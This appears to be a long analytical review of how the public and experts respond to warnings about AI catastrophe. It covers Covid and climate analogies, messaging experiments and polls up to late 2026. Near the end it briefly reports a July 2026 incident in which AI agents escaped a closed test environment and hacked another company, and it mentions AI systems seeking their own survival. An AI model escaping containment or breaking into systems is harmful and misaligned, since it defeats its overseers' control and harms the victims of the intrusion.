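The students' own explanations fit this better than they fit embarrassment. In a passage Grace quotes, those who hadn't reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many had taken it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room. They may not have known their own reasons. But in an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people also reacted less when others knew of an emergency, and embarrassment can hardly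 explain that, because nobody could see what they did.

Grace says she does feel shame about looking frightened, for instance when she wore a heavy respirator in 2021 and nobody else did. She would also find it hard to wear a cape in public, or to walk out of a room full of people because hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. So people may dislike standing out in general, rather than looking afraid in particular.

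An engineer who says nothing about AI because her colleagues say nothing isn't necessarily reassuring herself. She may think they know better, or she may be worried and unwilling to speak first. Yudkowsky would tell her to act now, since no alarm is coming. Grace doesn't think the lack of an alarm is by itself a reason to act, and would tell her to look at the evidence and allow for the general pressure to seem calm. People can also build alarms by deciding in advance what they will do if a certain thing happens. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of Grace's essay, counts 16 suggestions for countering excessive calm.

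### The month that governments lost

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna drew lessons from Covid for a scenario in which AI becomes powerful gradually instead of suddenly. Some of her colleagues found this scenario reassuring, because people could learn from small accidents, notice warning signs and agree in time that they had a problem.

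She argued that governments had all three opportunities with Covid and largely wasted them. They didn't apply the lessons of the 2003 SARS outbreak. Many failed to use February 2020 to buy protective equipment and prepare to test people. As late as March, articles dismissed the virus as no worse than flu. She called her argument "fairly speculative".

Some readers objected that a pandemic moves too fast to be a model for slow change, and that institutions might do better with years to prepare. Krakovna agreed that the comparison was uncertain. She suggested that the response in 2020 resembled what would happen if AI developed over months, and that the poor preparation before 2020 resembled what would happen if it took years. This is a fair answer, because governments had years in which preparing for a pandemic would have cost little. Darren McKee, author of a book about the dangers of AI,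 went further on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He pointed out that epidemiologists had said a pandemic was certain to come eventually, and that even after they proved right, people had done little more to protect themselves.

However, some countries did learn. After a deadly outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly. This is partly why it tested many more people than the United States in early 2020. South Koreans had lived through the MERS outbreak, whereas most Americans had only read about it. If AI is similar, a company or country that has had a serious AI accident may take the next warning more seriously than one that only heard about it.

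The lesson people draw from Covid also depends on which period they consider. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* criticizes comparisons between Covid and AI for being made during the pandemic instead of after it. In February 2020 governments looked negligent, but by April they had closed much of the world economy, and by December they were giving people vaccines that hadn't existed at the start of the year. A few years later, many people thought governments had overreacted.

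### The comet in *Don't Look Up*

In the film *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers find that a comet will destroy the Earth in six months. The president delays acting, television presenters make jokes, and the president's supporters adopt the title as a slogan. The director, Adam McKay, meant the film as a satire of the response to climate change.

*The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023) applied the film *Don't Look Up* to superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped found the Future of Life Institute. "I now feel that we're living the movie," he wrote, a line Harrison Dupré quoted in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to “Don't Look Up”*. Tegmark argued that governments would probably send a mission to deflect a large asteroid if astronomers found one heading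 for Earth, but that people were responding to the threat from AI with denial, mockery and resignation.

Resignation, mockery and denial have different causes. Someone who is resigned has accepted the warning and given up, much as Witte's model predicts for people who see no remedy. Mockery makes others more embarrassed to say they are worried. Denial may be a way of avoiding fear, but it may also be an honest opinion that Tegmark disagrees with.

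The film can't help anyone tell which it is, because its viewers know from the beginning that the comet is real. Its astronomers put the chance of a collision at 99.78%, and near the end anybody can see the comet by looking up. Real astronomers can calculate such odds too. In early 2025 they briefly gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and within days better measurements of its orbit reduced this to almost nothing. Nobody can calculate the risk from AI this way. Tegmark cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but only about 17% of the people contacted seem to have replied, and Grace had earlier quoted a median of 5%. Either figure would justify a good deal of caution, though both are far below the near certainty in the film.

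Sceptics also use climate change as an analogy. In 2009 the former American vice-president Al Gore cited a 75% chance that the Arctic Ocean would have no ice for part of the summer within five to seven years, though the scientist he named as his source didn't recognise the figure. The ice has shrunk a great deal since the 1980s, but millions of square kilometres still remain each summer. People who remember such forecasts, or Ehrlich's predictions of famine, may assume that the predicted AI catastrophe won't happen on schedule either.

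One missed forecast is weak evidence, since something with a 75% chance of happening fails to happen one time in four. Climate scientists' published projections of average temperature have also been much more accurate than the dramatic forecasts that politicians repeated. So sceptics who cite the missed Arctic forecast and believers who cite measured temperatures are both telling the truth.

### Matt Shumer's February 2020

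The Covid comparison reached its largest audience in February 2026, when Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, published an essay that began by asking readers to think back to February 2020. In the version Fortune printed, *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) wrote that "we're in the 'this seems overblown' phase of something much, much bigger than Covid." The essay got 73 million views on X in two days, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), which adds that such counts aren't always reliable. Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* gives a later figure of more than 80 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so we don't know how many people read or believed the essay.

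Shumer wrote mostly about jobs. He described telling an AI system what app he wanted, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to finished work. He expected lawyers, accountants and others who work on screens to have the same experience within one to five years. In the version published in Fortune, he doesn't mention extinction or losing control of AI. He advises readers to pay $20 a month for a good AI system, practise for an hour a day, save money and be careful about debt. In Witte's terms, he gave readers both a threat and something they could do about it, which people who warn of extinction can seldom do.

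The essay therefore bears on catastrophic risk only indirectly. If AI can do a programmer's work, a danger that depends on very capable AI becomes somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't follow that people would lose control of such a system. *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology's reply to Shumer, came closer to the subject by stressing that current systems are unpredictable and may have abilities nobody has thought of as they come closer to automating their own development.

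Shumer also explained why people disagreed with him. He wrote that anyone who still thought AI was "hitting a wall" hadn't used the current systems, had "an incentive to downplay what's happening", or was judging by what AI could do in 2024. The second explanation is a motive, and the other two are honest mistakes. He didn't allow for people who had used the latest systems and still thought he was wrong.

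Some of them soon replied. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, Om Malik (2026) collected several responses, including one from the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the essay "weaponized hype". Malik also recalled that in 2024 Shumer had presented an AI model as the best open-source one in the world, then apologised for getting ahead of himself after independent researchers couldn't reproduce its results. Readers may fairly give his word less weight because of this. But anyone with $20 could test much of what he said about software without relying on his word.

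Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of argument. An afternoon's work by an AI system was enough to convince Shumer, while his critics looked at the same technology and saw its limits. But public concern about AI had been growing since 2023 without any single event that convinced everyone, which is closer to what Grace expected.

Other critics accepted that AI was important but objected to the comparison with Covid. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, pointed out that a virus spreads whatever institutions do, whereas companies have to buy AI, fit it into their work and answer for its mistakes in court. TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026) similarly argued that Covid threatened everyone at once, while AI would affect one industry after another. These are good objections to a forecast about jobs, but they are weaker against the fear that somebody will use AI to make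 a virus or that a system will escape control, because neither would have to wait for companies to buy AI.

Others thought the comparison was apt, but for the opposite reason. A writer for The Cannon Online said that reading Shumer was like going back to the time when "the world started going insane over Covid-19." Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), complained of Shumer's "doomsday-packaging" and said that people's panicked behaviour was poorly judged even in a real pandemic. Both work with the Abundance Institute and want fewer legal limits on the use of AI. They worry that frightened voters will push legislators to restrict it, so they dislike the likely remedy as well as the warning.

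They also mention that the pandemic killed millions of people, so their complaint must be about the precautions, not the warnings of February 2020. A person can consistently think that the virus was dangerous, that the schools stayed closed too long, and that AI is dangerous too. And if Covid is evidence that experts are overconfident, we still can't tell from it which experts to doubt, since the overconfident ones in February 2020 were mostly telling people to calm down.

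### Covid, climate change and AI compared

| | Covid in early 2020 | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon events test the warning | Within weeks | Over decades | Perhaps only when it is too late, though smaller accidents may come first |
| Earlier cases of the same kind | Several, including the flu of 1918 and SARS | Natural changes in climate, but none that people caused | None |
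| Agreement among experts | Poor in February, much better by late March | Nearly complete on the cause, less so on how bad it will get | Poor |
| What people can measure | Cases and deaths, though badly at first | Temperature, sea level and carbon dioxide | What AI systems can do, but not the chance of a catastrophe |
| Party division in the United States | Small at first, then wide within months | Wide for decades | Less settled |
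| Cost of the remedy | Enormous and immediate | Large, but spread over decades | Unknown, and includes benefits that people would have to wait for |
| Interests of the people warning | Mostly scientists and officials with nothing to sell | Scientists, campaigners and some clean-energy companies | Scientists, campaigners and some heads of AI companies |

Expert agreement matters most to people who can't judge the evidence themselves. Nearly all specialists agree about climate change, but opinions about AI differ as widely as those of the worried experts and the sceptics who spent two months debating it in 2023. Doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe is therefore different from rejecting climate science, even if Donald Trump's word "hoax" could be used for both.

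The difference in the measurement row weakens Shumer's comparison in particular. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, recalls that people in the technology industry took Covid seriously early because they were used to exponential curves. Lammers and colleagues found that most people underestimate such growth, and they may well underestimate how fast AI is improving. But while twice as many Covid cases meant roughly twice as many deaths a few weeks later, nobody knows how the chance of a catastrophe changes when an AI system can do tasks twice as long.

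The people warning about AI also have different interests from those who warned about Covid. An epidemiologist in February 2020 might have hoped for research money or attention, but she wasn't selling the thing she warned about. Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who are building it. As with Max and Nadia, that affects how far their word can be trusted.

### What a precedent can and cannot support

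Each comparison does support a conclusion about how people respond to warnings. The smoke experiment suggests that many people in a profession may be worried without saying it, so their silence is poor evidence that they have looked for a danger and found none. Covid suggests that indifference can disappear within weeks when people see hospitals filling up, so today's opinions are a poor guide to how people would behave after a serious AI accident. Covid is less reassuring about a disaster that gives no visible warning. Climate change suggests that people can believe in a danger for decades, as the residents of Bygdaby did, and still live as though they had never heard of it.

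But people respond to false warnings in these ways too. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and most of her friends laugh at the idea. If people laugh at 80% of true warnings and 95% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 80/95, or about 0.84, and her estimate should fall slightly, to 8.6%. The laughter should raise her estimate only if people laugh at true warnings more often than at false ones, and nothing about Covid or climate change suggests that they do.

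Shumer's comparison of AI to Covid's "this seems overblown" phase has the same weakness. Every scare that really was overblown went through that phase too. People choose Covid as the precedent because they know how it ended, and others choose Ehrlich for the same reason.

A fairer method would be to list all the serious warnings that qualified people gave in some past year, and only then check how many came true. It would still be hard to decide who was qualified and which dangers were similar enough to AI to include. Like any such tally, the list would also contain no case of human extinction. At best, it would give Ana a better prior, and she would then have to look at evidence about AI itself.

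## Experiments with AI warnings, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have shown people warnings about AI and asked what they think. This tests responses to AI warnings directly, which comparisons with Covid and climate change can't do. On average, people become a little more worried. The studies mostly changed the message and didn't try to change people's motives, so it is harder to say why people don't become much more worried.

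### Headlines about extinction

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or making biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They published their plans in advance and recruited 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain.

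The researchers divided people at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points, but that result could more easily have been due to chance.

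The extinction headlines had no consistent effect on what people thought about AI's present harms. In the first experiment, they made people think AI slightly more capable of causing these harms too. In the second, people who read them thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, as the critics would have predicted. But Hoes and Gilardi had made 69 predictions across the three experiments, and about three of that many would appear to succeed by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop was no longer quite convincing, and it didn't reappear in the third and largest experiment.

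In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate about AI shouldn't be "either-or". His results support this for individuals, who can worry about current and future risks at once. However, parliaments have limited time, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects funding or regulators' attention.

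People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, but they rated the two about equally for how much each would matter if it happened. People probably give a high number to anything serious, much as people offered about the same money to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. A rating out of ten is therefore a poor guide to how much worse people think one danger, such as human extinction, is than another, such as misinformation.

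In the experiments, the average reader moved towards the warning, which counts against the idea that people generally recoil from the subject. Some readers may have moved less than they should have because they wanted to be reassured. We can't tell, because nobody knows how far five headlines ought to change a person's mind.

### Asking the same question twice

A cheaper method is to ask people how dangerous AI is, show them a warning and ask again. Georgiadis did this with 500 people in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023), showing each of them a news article or a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average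 of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk, and 79% then said they were more concerned.

Neither study had a control group that saw unrelated material. People who answer a question, watch a video about AI killing everyone, and then answer the same question again can easily guess which way the researcher hopes their answer will change. Wilson's participants could please him even more easily, because he asked them directly whether their concern had changed.

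Katja Grace and Nathan Young (2024) describe informal polls in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. They asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or take away much of its power, then showed each person one of eleven arguments and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

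Grace and Young included a dummy among the eleven arguments. They presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It was the third worst at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. One reader of the results pointed out that the argument is quite compelling as a case that AI will make music. So people who call a message compelling may not mean that it convinced them of the danger.

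The argument from expert opinion raised estimates least. Participants had started with an average estimate of 24%, and the text suggested that experts put the danger at around 5%, so a typical participant who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. The result therefore may not reflect distrust of experts.

Grace and Young also found that people responded to counterarguments. In a small first poll, they printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

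### An evening at Harvard

A talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 seems to have had a much larger effect. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the matched, anonymous answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. They were asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

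The median makes the change look bigger than it was. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. People chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the median rose by 20 points once enough people near the middle moved up one range.

People who knew less about the subject moved further:

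| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who weighed the arguments honestly would produce a table like this. A newcomer hears the arguments for the first time, while someone who has read about them for years learns little from an hour's discussion, just as four false alarms hardly changed the mind of the neighbour who had already seen 40 flood warnings. (Only two experts lowered their estimates.) But newcomers may also be more easily swayed by a confident speaker. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, so someone who had just changed their mind might have decided that they couldn't have known much before.

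The audience was also very unusual. About 180 people had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title says that everyone will die, and anyone who avoids frightening subjects would have stayed at home. Before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023 to a similar question, though the researchers weren't asked to assume that companies went unimpeded.

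There was no control group, so some of the rise might have come from answering the question twice. Some people may also have wanted to agree with the speaker they had just heard, although anonymity should have reduced that pressure. The results are consistent with real persuasion, but we can't tell how large the effect was or how long it lasted.

### Fear, hope and expert readers

A master's student at the University of Oxford tested the effect of fear by randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI. All three articles said that powerful AI might lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The frightening article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one started with the dangers and then described the work.

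The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. In the control group, 2% gave the risk of extinction the highest of seven ratings, compared with 9% of those who had read the frightening article. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Janis and Feshbach's account of defensive avoidance.

The mixed article comes closest to testing Witte's model on AI. If people dismiss a danger because they see no remedy, adding remedies to a frightening article should make them believe in the danger more. Instead, the mixed article made them believe in it somewhat less than the frightening article alone did. This is sensible, since a problem people are already working on is probably less likely to end in disaster. But people were more willing to support regulation if they thought it would work.

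Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect. They may have been protecting themselves or may have noticed that it gave only one side. The student used only one article of each kind, so other differences between the articles may explain some of the results. The student also later admitted testing too many things without firm predictions.

AI specialists were harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academic researchers, and randomly gave each one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including a measured one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but Field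 couldn't rule out chance as the cause, and the emotional reading was no more persuasive than the magazine article.

Field suggests people may have been defensive, but he didn't measure defensiveness. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so he could have detected only a large effect. Some who disliked their reading gave reasons a scientist might give about any subject. One complained that the text naively extended the line on a graph, and said nobody with a scientific mind would do that.

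Many of the experts also didn't know the arguments they were rejecting. About 63% had heard at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People less familiar with the idea were more likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks, and Field thinks that unfamiliarity may explain some of their scepticism. But the correlation was weak, and it may also arise because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

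### Which message would make you act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which warnings would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last.

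The method is called maximum difference scaling. On each of 15 screens, a participant saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and the least compelling. Each participant saw each message about three times. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and about zero if they pick it equally often as each.

Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to anyone, and the scores show only how the messages compared with each other. Participants had to choose a best and a worst message on every screen. A woman who would sign a petition about any of the 18 dangers, but found extinction the least pressing, would therefore help to put extinction at the bottom. A man who would never sign anything would still help to produce a winner.

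A low score doesn't show disbelief either. Someone might think that AI could well kill everyone and still choose the message about jobs, because her representative could do something about jobs. Wording also affected the scores. One message, which began "AI was a good therapist", greatly lowered the average for mental health. With only three messages on each theme, a clumsy sentence about extinction might have had the same effect.

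Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The test measured none of these tendencies, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of them for AI.

Their results fit the first reason poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although the subject is almost as grim. When focus groups discussed children, people repeatedly brought up two American teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The first reason also comes from terror management theory, whose best-known finding did not hold up in the 21-laboratory replication.

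Researchers could test the second reason by adapting Lammers and colleagues' step-by-step exercise with Covid cases to AI and seeing whether it changed people's views of the danger. The third reason fits the success of messages about jobs and children better, but the research behind it is mainly about memory. People remember information better when they connect it with themselves, but that doesn't show that they disbelieve other information. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, which could by itself make a message about jobs more compelling.

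Even the winning theme, jobs, may not get people to act. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The team had a campaigning purpose. Its members, who worked for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, think AI might cause human extinction and want laws to prevent it. They hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests and independent audits, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Many people who share their fears would have preferred the extinction messages to work best, so the result doesn't look like simple wishful thinking. But the team was also arguing for a strategy and sometimes overstated its case. In their summary, they called existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics",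 although it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

### From company heads to a real incident

Later focus groups suggest that some people doubted the warnings because the evidence was poor. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

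In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face incident that July, in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that people in the first round had dismissed as scaremongering now seemed plausible.

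Conservatives seem to have responded to better evidence. The incident had already happened, whereas they had to take the executives' word for a prediction and might reasonably have wondered what the executives would gain from it. If conservatives had rejected the first script because they didn't want the danger to be real, they should have resisted the more frightening script at least as much.

This evidence is only suggestive, because Engagious doesn't report how many people took part and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, in the second version it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. A proper experiment would give the two scripts to randomly chosen groups in the same week.

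The groups also supported six specific measures, such as government testing of AI systems and a way to switch them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted these measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Support for new AI laws therefore does not measure how many people believe the warnings.

### The reasons people give

Researchers can also ask people why they disagree with a warning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a survey of about 1,100 Americans, in which 342 disagreed with the statement. The researchers sorted these people's explanations by theme, though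 some fitted more than one theme and others fitted none.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason for disagreeing was about priorities, which people can cite without denying the danger. The statement prompted this answer by comparing AI with nuclear war. Younger people gave it more often than older people (43% against 28%), and many who gave it mentioned climate change. Some of those who disagreed might still support action against AI risk if they didn't have to rank it beside nuclear war.

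People who said AI isn't a threat yet may have assumed there would be time to respond later. Grace and Yudkowsky would both want to know what they expected to see before it became one. Some who trusted people to stay in control thought a computer can do only what someone programmed it to do. This is a mistake about how modern AI works, and people could make it whether or not they wanted to be reassured.

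Hardly anyone gave a reason that sounds like avoidance. One person came close, writing "I don't like the fearful/pessimistic approach" and adding that people should embrace AI. But Rethink Priorities cautions that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, as Kunda's account would also predict.

### Explanations tested on AI and explanations borrowed for it

Writers on AI risk often give explanations from other subjects as if researchers had confirmed them for AI. The table separates the two.

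| Explanation | Evidence from studies of AI warnings |
|---|---|
| Frightening warnings make people deny the danger | Tested in randomised experiments, which found no such effect on average |
| Talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms | Tested by Hoes and Gilardi, who found no consistent effect |
| People deny the danger because they see no remedy | Partly tested in the Oxford dissertation, with no sign of it |
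| People distrust those who give the warning | Suggested by Engagious, but without a controlled comparison |
| People avoid reminders of death | Untested, and borrowed from terror management theory |
| People underestimate exponential growth | Untested, and borrowed from studies of numbers and Covid |
| People ignore dangers with no link to their own lives | Not tested separately from how likely they think those dangers are |
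| People follow their party | Surveys only |
| People dislike the remedy | Surveys and focus groups only |
| People protect their jobs or investments | No experiment seems to have tested this |

Researchers could test how party cues affect responses to AI warnings, but the results might change as politicians take sides. According to *How new issues become polarized*, early AI policy had broad support from American legislators of both parties, partly because neither party had yet told its supporters what to think. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) still found Republicans and Democrats about equally concerned about AI in daily life. In May 2026, Axios (2026) reported that more Republicans than Democrats had become more positive about AI over the previous year, and suggested that President Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured some of them. To check this, a researcher could show Republicans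 the same warning with and without Trump's opinion of it. As in earlier studies of party cues, though, people who trust Trump might treat his opinion as information.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* is an experiment on identity, registered to run from August to November 2026. Participants say what they expect AI to do before the researcher asks some of them to think about their economic identity. The main outcome is how they divide $100 between four organisations. The experiment may show that identity affects which consequences of AI people want to address, but it isn't designed to show whether identity changes their belief in a catastrophe.

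There is even less direct evidence for solution aversion. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who see AI as more of a risk than an opportunity prefer rules that put safety first, while left-right ideology predicted little. But someone might favour strict rules because she fears AI, or play down the danger because she dislikes strict rules, and a survey can't separate the two. Researchers could test for solution aversion with Campbell and Kay's design, giving half of a group a warning with a proposal for an international ban and the other half the same warning with a proposal for prizes for safety research. If belief in the danger differed between the halves, the researchers would still have to check whether the ban had made the people giving the warning seem less trustworthy.

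The most common accusation on both sides of the AI debate is that the other side is influenced by money and careers. A researcher could test a small version of this claim fairly easily by giving half of the participants shares in an AI company and the other half shares of equal value in a water company, then paying everyone for accurate predictions of AI accidents. If those with AI shares predicted fewer accidents, their financial stake probably influenced them. As in Stoetzer and Zimmermann's $20 experiment, though, the participants would have far less at stake than people do in real life.

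## Public opinion on AI catastrophe, 2023 to December 2026

In September 2026, 63% of Americans told a pollster that there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. Far fewer put AI among their top political issues, and about 300 people joined what its organisers called the largest protest ever held about AI safety. People who explain why the public resists warnings about AI usually assume that it does, but most respondents in this poll agreed with the warning. We need to know what they meant by that before asking why they stay calm.

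### The first polls, 2023 to 2025

In the spring of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and 44% said very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%). In April, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults much the same question but added deadlines. It found that 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. The share of Americans who believed in the danger could therefore be given as 44%, 22% or 9%, depending on the question. Some of the difference is to be expected, because a catastrophe has more time to happen in 50 years than in 10.

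In the same survey, 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's harmful effects. When they had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, fewer than chose asteroids or pandemics.

Some people might have hidden their fears to avoid sounding unhinged. Rethink Priorities checked this by asking respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, since people have less reason to be guarded about someone else's opinion. The median guess was 13% and the average was 18%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. A few people may have hidden their fears, or respondents may have overestimated how many others held this view.

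In June 2023 Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans online. They had randomly split the participants into two groups and asked one to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before the survey. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Lonelier and more neurotic people tended to have a more negative view of AI. Temperament may bias gloomy people's views of AI, and may bias cheerful people's views just as much in the other direction. Hedrih (2026) described these results in the present tense in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, although they were almost three years old by then.

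More recent polls had different results. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63% also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Any resistance to these beliefs had not stopped most respondents from holding them.

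### Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei and Trump

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and explained why on X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Many others had given similar warnings. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, reports some theories about why this one spread further. The Hugging Face hack that summer had given people a real example of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and many were already anxious about data centres and jobs.

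The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans at "more than ten per cent within the next decade". (The Irish Times reported the timeframe as by 2030.) On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow improvements in AI's capabilities, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed.

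When a reporter asked President Trump on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said he had none and was worried about losing the AI race. Three days later, he told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. In posts the same day, he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation of his links with Russia.

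Trump also asked why company heads would want rules that could cripple their own businesses. He meant this as grounds for suspicion. But a warning against the speaker's own interests is normally stronger evidence, as it was when Max admitted the danger. To support his suspicion, Trump would need to show that the rules would help those companies, perhaps by hurting smaller rivals more.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers broke with Trump and said they took the risks seriously, according to an MS NOW report cited in Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's view "the least popular position in America", and Senator John Kennedy worried that AI systems might become something like an independent species that no longer works for us.

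House Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump by giving his remark a milder meaning, saying the president was telling people "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". But Hubinger hadn't said everyone would be dead by then. If he put the chance only a little above 10%, he thought people would probably still be alive.

### What the pollsters asked

Pollsters questioned Americans about all this within days. The table includes two earlier polls for comparison.

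| Poll | People asked | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
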